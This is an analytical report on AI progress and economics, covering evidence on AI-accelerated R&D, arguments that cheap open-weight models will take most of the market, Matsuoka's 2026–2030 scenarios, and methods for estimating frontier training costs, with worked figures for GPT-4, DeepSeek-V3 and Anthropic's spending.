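GPT-5 shows that a new method can temporarily substitute for a larger training run. If developers kept finding such methods, AI could continue to improve rapidly even after spending levelled off. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, estimates how much three sources contribute to recent growth. Each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment in computing hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply effective compute roughly tenfold a year. If investment stopped growing, improvements in chips and algorithms would still multiply it by about 4.5 a year.

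That calculation assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues they would improve more slowly, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute. Barnett's finding that the compute needed to discover major improvements doubles each year also suggests a slowdown. Developers could avoid it only if researchers learned much more from each experiment, and some expect AI to make that possible. Toner, Beers and colleagues reported in *When AI Builds AI* that some specialists see the growing use of AI in research as a step towards full automation and much faster progress, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

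The best evidence for faster progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined data on Anthropic's models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors,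 less than a year away.

However, the estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4× when models from other developers are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli objected that METR had credited AI with gains that also depended on compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a developer has reason to buy more R&D compute. If Anthropic did so, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. R&D compute could explain much of the faster progress even if training compute does not.

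Google's evidence gives less support to the idea that AI is already speeding up research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report Google published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article used the term broadly, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu had also said that agents controlled part of DeepMind's computing budget and ran experiments for the next Gemini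 model, but that full self-improvement was still far away.

Both statements from Google could be true. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up the overall pace if the remaining problems are harder, or if the steps that still need people delay the rest. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment of that pace, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression in an interview. But that finding may be out of date if agents have since taken on much more of the work.

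OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured how coding agents affect the company's research, also found their performance uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on these agents, so a developer that uses AI to do research still needs chips.

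The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to contribute. If growth in compute fell from 4× to 2× a year, research labour would have to grow nearly 7× a year, instead of 1.6×, to keep the time horizon on its old path. OpenAI researchers' use of agents was growing faster than that in autumn 2026, but spending on agents is a poor measure of useful research. The developers that report faster progress have also been adding compute rapidly, so their experience cannot show how well AI-run research would work once that growth stopped.

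## The view that cheap copies will take most of the market

Some observers expect frontier developers to lose most of their business to models that cost far less and work nearly as well. The simplest argument is that rivals will soon copy whatever the leaders build. A more mathematical argument is that, even without copying, extra computing eventually improves models too little for customers to notice.

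### The "no moat" memo

The best-known early statement of this view came from inside Google. According to Fortune (2023), a senior engineer named Luke Sernau circulated a memo in early April 2023 arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, the investor Warren Buffett's term for lasting protection against competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

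Sernau pointed to what outsiders had achieved since March, when someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model. Many of them used low-rank adaptation, which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers to adjust their effect. Adapting a model this way cost about $100 and took less than a day. Researchers at Berkeley spent $100 training a model called Koala, and in more than half of comparisons people either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau concluded that few people would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

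Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo, and the memo's evidence was weak. The $100 covered only the last step of training, because Meta had already paid for pretraining. Sernau was right that others would catch up with the leading models of the time, but customers kept paying for newer ones.

### Why a small budget might be enough

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that "meek" models, those from a developer with a small fixed budget, will eventually perform nearly as well as models from a developer whose budget keeps growing. In the paper's example, both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The leader then multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, while the other never spends more than $1,000 on a run.

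Both benefit from better chips, which provide 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. Gundlach and colleagues put these rates into a scaling law with a floor of 1.7:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

The floor is the same for both developers, so it cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other. After *t* years the difference is

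$$\Delta L = 1070\left[(3.9^{\,t}\,C_0)^{-0.155} - (14^{\,t}\,C_0)^{-0.155}\right]$$

where *C*₀ is the 10²⁰ FLOP they started with.

| Years | Leader's budget for one run | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
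| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage peaks after 3.3 years. After that, the leader has almost no loss left to remove, while the small developer still makes large gains from better chips and algorithms. The timing depends on the scaling law's exponent: with 0.057, from an older law, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

Under the same equations, the small developer also falls further behind in time. It needs 1.93 years to make the progress the leader makes in one, so it matches the leader's fifth-year model in year 10 and its tenth-year model in year 19. Real imitators follow much more closely because they increase their budgets and learn from the leaders' models.

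Running a model favours the small developer even more than training does. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from falling prices that a fixed budget per token pays for a model nine times larger each year. They also found that the gap between the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and the best at any price had narrowed quickly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. When they fixed the number of parameters instead of the price, the gap seemed to stay the same or widen.

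Gundlach and colleagues assume that models are learning to predict a fixed body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. They were unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, where a model can develop skills that no text contains, or to contests in which a small advantage decides the winner.

### When the gap closes and when it grows

A year later the same three researchers and two colleagues revised the argument. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, showed that the result depends on how one measures capability. Let *P*(*C*) be a model's performance with effective compute *C*, and let the leader's compute grow by a factor *b* each year and the small developer's by a smaller factor *a*. The measure is "meek" if the gap eventually disappears:

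$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^tC_0) - P(a^tC_0)\right] = 0$$

Otherwise it is "mighty". Any measure with an upper bound is meek, because both developers eventually approach the bound. An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. The logarithm of each developer's compute grows in proportion to time, so the ratio of the two logarithms settles at log *b* / log *a*. The difference between the developers' values of log log *C* therefore settles at a constant and never closes. For any measure that grows faster, the gap is at least as persistent.

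The same models can look meek on one measure and mighty on another. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps, and a model gets each one wrong with probability ε. The longest task it can finish half the time has about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. If a cheap model fails on 1% of steps and a frontier model on 0.1%, they can manage about 69 and 690 steps. Suppose the cheap model later improves to 0.1% and the frontier model to 0.001%. The difference in error rates has shrunk from 0.9 percentage points to 0.1, but the difference in task length has grown from about 620 steps to more than 68,000.

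Fogelson and colleagues applied this to METR's time horizons as an illustration, not a forecast. They assumed that the frontier's horizon keeps doubling every seven months and that a fixed-budget developer, level with the frontier when GPT-4 came out, has since moved along the same path at 55% of the speed. Their published figures imply that at the end of 2030 the frontier model's time horizon would be 65 times as long as the fixed-budget model's. On four-hour tasks, the frontier model would succeed 99% of the time and the fixed-budget model 77%. By the end of 2035, the gap on those tasks would shrink to about 2 percentage points, even though the frontier model's time horizon would be about 950 times as long as the fixed-budget model's.

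Customers who want a four-hour job done reliably would eventually have little reason to pay for the frontier model, but those who want to hand over ever longer projects would still have a reason to. Similarly, the best chess programs keep improving, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, and most players don't need anything stronger.

Even on a bounded measure, convergence can take many years, and it is slower if the leaders keep their best algorithms secret. It also matters little in a market where only the best model wins the contract. Fogelson and colleagues considered revenue an especially important measure because the leaders can keep expanding only if revenue grows fast enough with compute.

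### Matsuoka's luxury and mass markets

Satoshi Matsuoka, of Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, turned these ideas into a cost forecast in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026). He expects AI to develop like the car industry, with frontier developers selling a luxury product to the few customers who need it and open-weight models doing most routine work.

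The forecast of training costs has few inputs. A frontier run costs $1.5 billion in 2026, and its compute grows 2.5 times a year. The price of computing falls by 25% a year if memory gets cheaper from 2028, or by 10% if the shortage lasts. Matching the previous frontier costs $40 million in 2026 and 40% less each year, because imitators can start from an open-weight model and improve it with reinforcement learning and distillation. By 2030 this gives

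$$\$1.5\text{bn} \times (2.5 \times 0.75)^4 \approx \$18\text{bn}$$

$$\$1.5\text{bn} \times (2.5 \times 0.90)^4 \approx \$38\text{bn}$$

$$\$40\text{m} \times 0.6^4 \approx \$5\text{m}$$

The frontier run would then cost 3,600 to 7,400 times as much as the copy, compared with about 40 times in 2026.

Both ends of this range are uncertain. Training costs have recently grown 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate the frontier run would cost $225 billion by 2030, so Matsuoka assumes a sharp slowdown. The $5 million figure excludes the cost of pretraining the open-weight model the imitator starts from. Copying will stay that cheap only if someone keeps paying to develop new open-weight models and releasing them.

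Matsuoka also argued that owners of older chips can run these models more cheaply than anyone who buys new chips. A model has to read its parameters from memory to generate each token, so Matsuoka compared the cost per petabyte of data read. A new Nvidia GB300 chip costs $55,000, or $82,500 with networking and its share of the building. Spread over four years, the $82,500 comes to $2.35 an hour, and power and operations add $0.40. The chip reads about 16 petabytes an hour, which works out to $0.174 per petabyte. An H100 that its owner has already paid off costs $0.32 an hour to run and reads 6 petabytes an hour, or $0.054 per petabyte.

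Newcomers therefore pay 3.2 times as much as established owners in 2026. Matsuoka expected this ratio to fall to 1.9 in 2027, then rise again to between three and four as newer chips were paid off. Old chips are less suited to very large models, though. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, fills about ten H100s but only three GB300s. Costs also depend heavily on how busy the chips are. A study that Matsuoka cites found that generating a million tokens on identical H100s could cost from $0.21 to $15.25.

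### How much demand the new data centres need

If cheap models take most of the work, data centres need a great deal of it to pay for themselves. Matsuoka estimated that announced plans would multiply capacity by about 2.6 between 2026 and 2029. Meanwhile, better software would cut the data a chip has to read for each token by 30% a year. If the number of tokens grows by a factor *g* each year and the chips are full at the start, the share in use after three years is roughly

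$$U = \frac{(0.7\,g)^3}{2.6}$$

With *g* = 1.5, less than half the capacity would be in use in 2029. With *g* = 2, the data centres would be full, and with *g* = 2.5, demand would be about twice the supply. Matsuoka therefore put the break-even point at about twofold growth a year for four years. The break-even *g* falls to 1.6 if software improves by only 15% a year and rises to 2.4 if it improves by 45%.

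Data centres also need some customers who pay premium prices. Matsuoka thought 10% to 20% of tokens might sell at those prices. If premium prices fall along with cheap ones and memory stays expensive, chips bought in 2028 or 2029 would need to sell 21% to 38% of their tokens at premium prices. If premium prices hold, those chips would be a safe investment, and the worst investment would be chips bought at peak prices in 2026, which would need to sell 31% of their tokens at premium prices.

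Token use was growing four- to sevenfold a year in mid-2026, but Matsuoka thought the underlying rate was only two- to threefold. Some of the growth came from unrequested AI summaries in search results, subsidised prices, and AI agents rereading the same material. Companies had also begun to ration their use. Fortune (2026) reported in September that among the heaviest users on Ramp, an expense-management platform, spending was tapering off at about $7,200 per employee per month.

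Later figures show no general fall in demand. OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every developer, handled 31 trillion tokens a week in late May. By October it was handling 164 trillion, according to Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Some of this usage probably moved from other suppliers, but growth on that scale makes a sudden slump in 2026 unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about whether demand will keep doubling until 2030.

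### Five scenarios

Matsuoka combined growth in demand, premium prices and the memory shortage into five scenarios for 2026 to 2030.

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Landlord Oligopoly | 25% | Demand grows about twofold a year. Owners of older chips set the price of routine work, and frontier developers rent from them. |
| Commoditization Crash | 25% | Demand grows less than 1.7-fold a year, or premium prices fall along with cheap ones. Recent data centres lose much of their value, and a major developer needs new funding or merges. |
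| Jevons Absorption | 20% | Demand grows at least 2.5-fold a year, and AI agents use all the new capacity. Frontier developers keep their premium for long, difficult tasks. |
| System-Layer Re-differentiation | 18% | Premium prices hold, but models become interchangeable for most work. Profits move to the software that chooses a model for each request and to private data. |
| Geopolitical Bifurcation | 12% | Governments restrict trade in model weights. Western customers depend on closed models, and much of the rest of the world uses Chinese open-weight ones. |

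The third scenario takes its name from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal.

The probabilities are Matsuoka's own judgement, not outputs of the cost model, and they changed over five rounds of revision. The probability of a crash rose from 15% to 30%, first because newcomers never closed the cost gap in the model, and then because Matsuoka lowered the estimate of underlying demand. It fell to 25% after reviewers objected that a few weeks of rationing were too little evidence. Matsuoka built the model and drafted the paper with Anthropic's Claude, and credited OpenAI's ChatGPT with comments that helped moderate the probabilities. Matsuoka pointed out that both companies have a stake in the answer.

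Faster growth in token use would make Jevons Absorption more likely, while slower growth or falling premium prices would make the crash more likely. Faster gains in efficiency would also make a crash more likely, because each token would then need less hardware. The scenarios overlap, so the figures are best read as a rough ranking. Matsuoka noted, for example, that trade restrictions could occur within several of the other scenarios.

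### Why buyers still pay for the best models

The main evidence against cheap models taking most of the market is that customers keep paying much more for better ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists OpenRouter's prices per million output tokens on 19 June 2026: $30 for GPT-5.5, $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $4.10 for GLM-5.2. By Matsuoka's figures, Anthropic accounted for about 42% of OpenRouter's revenue in late May but 11% of its tokens. On average, an Anthropic token brought in nearly six times as much revenue as a token from another developer.

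Cheap models have gained far more in volume than in revenue. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet supplied less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. By mid-2026, according to Matsuoka, Chinese open-weight models alone supplied about 60%, so cheap models already have most of OpenRouter's market when it is measured in tokens.

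Zhang and colleagues estimated that on OpenRouter, a one-standard-deviation improvement in capability multiplies a model's share of tokens by about 15, while a 10% price cut raises it by only about 7%. On those figures, a model one standard deviation behind would have to cost about a fiftieth as much to win the same share. These estimates may understate how much buyers care about price, because expensive models can have strengths that tests miss. *State of AI* (2026) found an even weaker response to price, with usage only 0.5% to 0.7% higher for models that cost 10% less. That comparison has a similar weakness, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. When Demirer and colleagues compared suppliers of the same model, a 1% price cut raised usage by slightly more than 1%.

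How much buyers value capability also depends on the work. Zhang and colleagues found that in programming, a frontier model loses half its share within nine weeks as better models appear. In role-play this takes about seven months, and in translation they found no decline in the first year. This fits the distinction between bounded and unbounded measures, since a translation can be good enough, but a programmer can always give a better model a larger job.

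OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models easily, while large companies seem more attached to the leading models. Forkast, citing the data firm Silicon Data, reported that about 95% of business use was still on frontier models. Fortune found that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used open-source or Chinese models. YipitData, which tracks spending on cloud services, found that business customers were moving more of their tokens to expensive models.

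Those who expect cheap models to win reply that most work does not need the best model. The investor Tunguz calculated that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models below the state of the art. The six most popular of these offered about 77% of frontier performance for 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of assisted programming costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. The paper concludes that competition mainly threatens revenue from the models themselves, so developers that also sell other services are better protected.

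Some of the cheaper alternatives come from the leading developers themselves. Companies that use Ramp were steering staff away from flagship models and towards OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet, according to Fortune. In *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, Martindale (2026) wrote that mid-tier models offer 90% of flagship capability for a sixth of the cost. A customer who switches from a developer's flagship to its mid-tier model still pays that developer, but contributes less money towards its next frontier model.

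By the summer of 2026, prices had fallen for cheaper models but not for flagships. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, but that flagships did not follow the same pattern. Google's flagship price rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations, according to Tunguz. OpenAI's 80% price cut that July applied only to GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its series. DeepSeek raised some prices as much as 14-fold in August, Forkast reported.

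Prices per token can also make cheap models look cheaper than they are. In the tests in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B wrote about ten times as many tokens as OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.1 Sol when it reasoned before answering, and it cost $0.83 per run, compared with $0.61 for Sol. But another closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $4.41. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 20 models and found that scores generally rose with the logarithm of price, so each equal gain in score meant multiplying the price by roughly the same factor. DeepSeek V3.2 was an exception, scoring higher than GPT-5 Mini at about a fifth of the price.

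The stronger reply is that the premium does not last. Across all uses on OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from other developers take about four fifths of the lost share, though many of these are rival frontier models rather than cheap copies. The older model's price hardly changes, because customers leave before the developer cuts the price. A developer's overall lead in capability fades more slowly, by about 40% to 50% a year, because the developer can use some of what it learned from one model in the next. It still has to pay for new models to continue charging a premium.

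## How well anyone knows what training costs

Even a careful outside estimate of a model's training cost can be wrong by a factor of three or four, and people often compare figures that cover different things. Researchers know how fast training costs are growing better than they know the cost of any one model, but small disagreements about the growth rate lead to very large differences in forecasts for the 2030s.

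### Three ways to estimate the cost

The most detailed public estimates come from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They selected 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute at its release.

Their preferred method produces an amortised cost, which is the share of a chip's purchase price charged to one training run according to how long the run uses the chip. Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, and Cottier and colleagues assumed a loss of about 28% a year. An hour's use of one chip then costs roughly

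$$\text{cost per chip-hour} \approx V \times \frac{0.32}{8760}$$

where *V* is the chip's value when training starts, 0.32 is the continuous rate of loss that produces a 28% fall over a year, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, sold for about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66 and the network between servers by another 1.23, which makes about $30,600. A year later the same equipment is worth about $22,200, so each hour of training costs $0.82. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the hourly figure by the number of chip-hours in the final training run and added the cost of electricity.

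A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the price of renting the same chip from a cloud company. Rental prices are easier to find, but large developers usually own their chips or negotiate a discount. Cottier and colleagues used the price for a three-year commitment, and their results were still, on average, about twice the amortised costs.

To estimate the full cost of development, Cottier and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They multiplied the compute of each final run by a factor that covers experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. They had little evidence for this factor. The developers of OPT-175B had put its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, while for GPT-3 the smaller published versions alone added about 14%. Cottier and colleagues used a range of 1.2 to 4, with a median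 of 2.2. For staff, they counted the people credited in each model's paper, assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on it, and multiplied by typical pay of $330,000 a year, including shares.

AI chips made up 44% of the average cost of a final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. Over the whole development of the four models, staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. Staff probably make up a smaller share now, judging by Anthropic's spending in 2026.

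The cost of a final training run had grown 2.4× a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0× to 2.9×). Estimates based on rental prices gave almost the same growth rate, 2.5× a year, because an error that doubles every estimate leaves the growth rate unchanged. A method can therefore be unreliable for the cost of a single model and still measure growth fairly well.

### Several correct answers for one model

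The published figures for GPT-4 look contradictory until one asks what each of them covers.

| What the figure covers | Figure for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy for the final run | $40 million |
| Amortised hardware for the whole development | $90 million |
| Training cost according to OpenAI's Sam Altman | more than $100 million |
| Buying the training hardware outright | $800 million |

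Altman did not explain what the $100 million included, according to *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). But if hardware made up 47% to 64% of development costs, as in the study by Cottier and colleagues, $90 million of hardware implies a total of $140 million to $190 million, which is consistent with Altman's figure.

Before training can start, a developer needs the $800 million to buy the equipment, or has to rent it from a company that has spent that much, even though the run uses up only a twentieth of the equipment's value. The purchase price is therefore a better measure of how hard it is to enter the market, while the amortised cost better reflects what a developer has to earn back from a model.

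### How far off the estimates could be

Cottier and colleagues calculated that the true amortised cost of a model trained on Nvidia chips could be 0.3 to 4 times their estimate. For GPT-4, that means $12 million to $160 million. The largest source of error is the number of chip-hours, which could be wrong by a factor of three, followed by the price of a chip, by a factor of two.

Estimates for Google's models are even less certain because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them. For the fourth generation, Cottier and colleagues estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 per chip. An Nvidia-style chip with the same performance would have sold for about $12,100. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. This choice explains why Gemini Ultra appears to have cost less than GPT-4, at $30 million, although Google used more than twice as much compute to train it.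 Without the models trained on TPUs, estimated costs grow about 3× a year instead of 2.4×.

Very few developers have published enough for anyone to check these methods. Meta is one exception. Its training log for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or just under $2 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million, 25% too low, and the amortised method gave $700,000, 65% too low. Another check comes from BLOOM, an open-weight model built by an international group of researchers. Its final run probably cost about $1.2 million, while the rental method gave $2 million and the amortised method gave $0.8 million to $0.9 million. All four estimates fall within the stated margins of error, but both models date from 2022 and are small by current standards.

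Epoch AI's updated list runs to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 after a final training run that cost an estimated $500 million. The list still shows costs growing 2.4× a year. But it includes no models from Anthropic and none from OpenAI after GPT-4, so the recent trend reflects only developers that disclosed enough to be included. Some older estimates are also hard to reconcile, such as $5 million for GPT-3.5 and $200,000 for Google's FLAN 137B, which used similar amounts of training compute. Different chips could explain part of that gap, and errors in the inputs probably explain some of the rest.

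### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

In January 2025, many investors and journalists took a figure of $5.6 million as evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched American developers for a tiny fraction of their spending. DeepSeek had published the figure a month earlier in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3. The company calculated it by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for the 2.788 million hours of training on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

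Most developers do not publish chip-hours. An outsider then has to start from training compute and use the standard formula, which Denain and Wu applied to MiniMax and Z.ai:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the number of operations that one chip actually performs in an hour. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H800 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Denain and Wu assumed that utilisation in pretraining would usually be between 0.15 and 0.35, and that an hour would cost between $1.50 and $3.00. With the most favourable values, DeepSeek-V3 would cost

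$$\frac{3.3\times10^{24}}{9.89\times10^{14}\times 0.35\times 3600}\times \$1.50 \approx \$4.0\text{m}$$

and with the least favourable

$$\frac{3.3\times10^{24}}{9.89\times10^{14}\times 0.15\times 3600}\times \$3.00 \approx \$18.5\text{m}$$

The highest cost estimate is 4.7 times the lowest, even though both use the same model, chip and training compute. Utilisation and price are unlikely to both be at their extremes at once. Denain and Wu's limits are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so if the two vary independently, the top of the middle 80% of estimates is about three times the bottom.

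DeepSeek's own chip-hour figure implies a utilisation of about 0.33, near the top of the range. With the chip-hours known, only the price per chip-hour is uncertain, which puts the cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. The $5.6 million figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of those chip-hours.

A chip's peak speed is higher for 8-bit numbers than for 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek did much of its training with 8-bit numbers. For models trained this way, Denain and Wu used a peak speed about 1.5 times the 16-bit figure. An outsider who did the same for DeepSeek-V3 without lowering the assumed utilisation would estimate its training cost at $2.6 million to $12 million.

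### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek's technical report says the $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3. The figure excludes staff costs, as well as earlier research and experiments on the model's design, training methods and data. It also assumes the chips were rented by the hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, where the run would have taken about 57 days. If a company bought such a cluster and used it for four years, this run would account for only about 4% of the purchase price.

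If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole effort would have needed roughly $25 million to $58 million worth of computing. Much larger figures describe the company as a whole, such as the research firm SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips over its history.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that month that V3 was about as cheap as the steady fall in training costs would suggest. He added that Anthropic had spent only a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As the head of a competitor, Amodei had an interest in playing down DeepSeek's achievement, but he used the right measure, comparing the cost of one final training run with that of another.

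Llama 3.1 405B allows a similar comparison, with figures that outsiders can check more easily. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's final training run cost $50 million, about nine times as much as DeepSeek's. Meta's run also used about 11 times as much compute. DeepSeek therefore paid no less per operation than Meta did, even allowing for the difference between rental and amortised prices. It saved money by needing far fewer operations, mostly because V3 uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token.

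### How much goes to final runs

Denain and Wu's comparison also covers Z.ai, where final runs took nearly as small a share of R&D compute spending as at OpenAI.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

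These shares suggest that Cottier and colleagues allowed too little for experiments. Their factor of 1.2 to 4 means a final run takes between 25% and 83% of development compute, while Denain and Wu's shares correspond to factors of about 4.4, 8 and 10. The estimates differ partly because Cottier and colleagues tried to count the work behind one model, whereas Denain and Wu counted all of a company's R&D compute. Developers may also experiment more now than in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

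The new shares have wide margins of error too. Denain and Wu took R&D spending from MiniMax's and Z.ai's accounts but had to estimate the cost of the final runs with the standard formula. For OpenAI, both numbers are estimates. Denain and Wu also had to decide which spending went to which models, and assumed that companies pay for a model about three months before releasing it.

A single model can change the result, as with MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% estimate is probably too low, because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its published figure covers only computing services from other companies and omits hardware that Z.ai owned.

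Reinforcement learning also makes costs harder to estimate, because chips run less efficiently when a model is generating attempts at a task than when it is training on them. Denain and Wu's article gives a utilisation of 0.05 to 0.20 for this stage in one place and 0.01 to 0.10 in another. The choice between these ranges mattered less when post-training was a hundredth of the work, but it could change the estimated cost of a current reasoning model considerably.

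These figures are all shares of spending. Chips used for experiments often sit idle between runs or while researchers fix errors, so final runs account for a larger share of a company's computing operations than of its spending.

### What company accounts add

Anthropic's preparations for a stock-market listing let outsiders test an estimate of a frontier developer's spending. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025 had relied on financial projections that The Information reported that December. Reuters later saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, and *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) summarised the figures.

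| Anthropic's spending in 2025 | Estimate from press reports | Draft prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion |
| Everything else | $2.9 billion | $5.32 billion |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion |

The estimate for compute was only about 7% too low, but the estimate for everything else missed nearly half of the spending. One possible reason is that Epoch AI calculated total expenses from a projected loss that excluded depreciation and some other costs, and companies often leave share-based pay out of such figures too.

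The estimate of $6.8 billion consisted of $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. The Information reported the training figure, while Epoch AI derived the inference figure from Anthropic's revenue and profit margin. If inference cost $2.7 billion and the rest of the $7.33 billion went to research and training, the press reports understated training by about $500 million.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of the prospectus, followed on 26 October. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).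 If those two uses account for nearly the whole bill, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on R&D compute in six months. If the split was the same in 2025, it spent about $4.9 billion that year, so the press figure of $4.1 billion was about right, though probably somewhat low.

OpenAI's accounts reveal less about training. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited statement for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that the statement shows costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. The payments to Microsoft, about $16 billion or $17 billion, include spending on inference, so they are consistent with the $9 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on R&D compute that year, but also with many other figures.

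Even a complete breakdown of R&D compute would not show how much any one model cost. One experiment can improve several models, and a developer may pay for a run in one accounting period and release the model in the next.

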